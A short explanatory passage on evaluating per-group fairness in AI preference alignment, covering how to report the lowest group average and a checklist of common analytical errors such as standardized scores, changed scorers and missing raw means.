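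A company with many user groups should report the lowest group average as well as the overall one. *APPA* (2026), which presents a method for aligning a model with several groups, reports both in its evaluation. The lowest average should be read with some caution because chance pulls it down. If ten groups get equally good service and each average has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest will be about 0.03 below the true value. A new sample from the lowest group will show whether it really is behind.

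### Signs of a faulty analysis

Anyone judging another team's analysis should look for these problems:

- **A fairness dashboard shows standardized scores.** Every group will average zero.
- **Satisfaction determines the groups.** The analysis then compares unhappy users only with one another.
- **Flagged survey questions disappear without an inquiry.** The flag may have marked a real failure of the service.
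- **The correction equals the gap.** Someone has probably subtracted the difference between the groups' averages and called it scale use.
- **The ceiling comes only from the current model.** A model that learned little from B can't show how well B could be served.
- **The scorer changed between measurements.** The team has to rescore the old answers before comparing them with new ones.
- **A small sample stands in for equality.** A difference that isn't significant among 50 people may still be large.
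- **Only one anchor appears.** Readers can't tell how far the result depends on it.
- **Users can't see or correct their group.** Wang and colleagues recommend letting people see their assigned preference group, change it or opt out. Someone in the wrong group distorts its average and may also get answers meant for other people.
- **The raw means are missing.** Without them, nobody outside the team can check any of the corrections.
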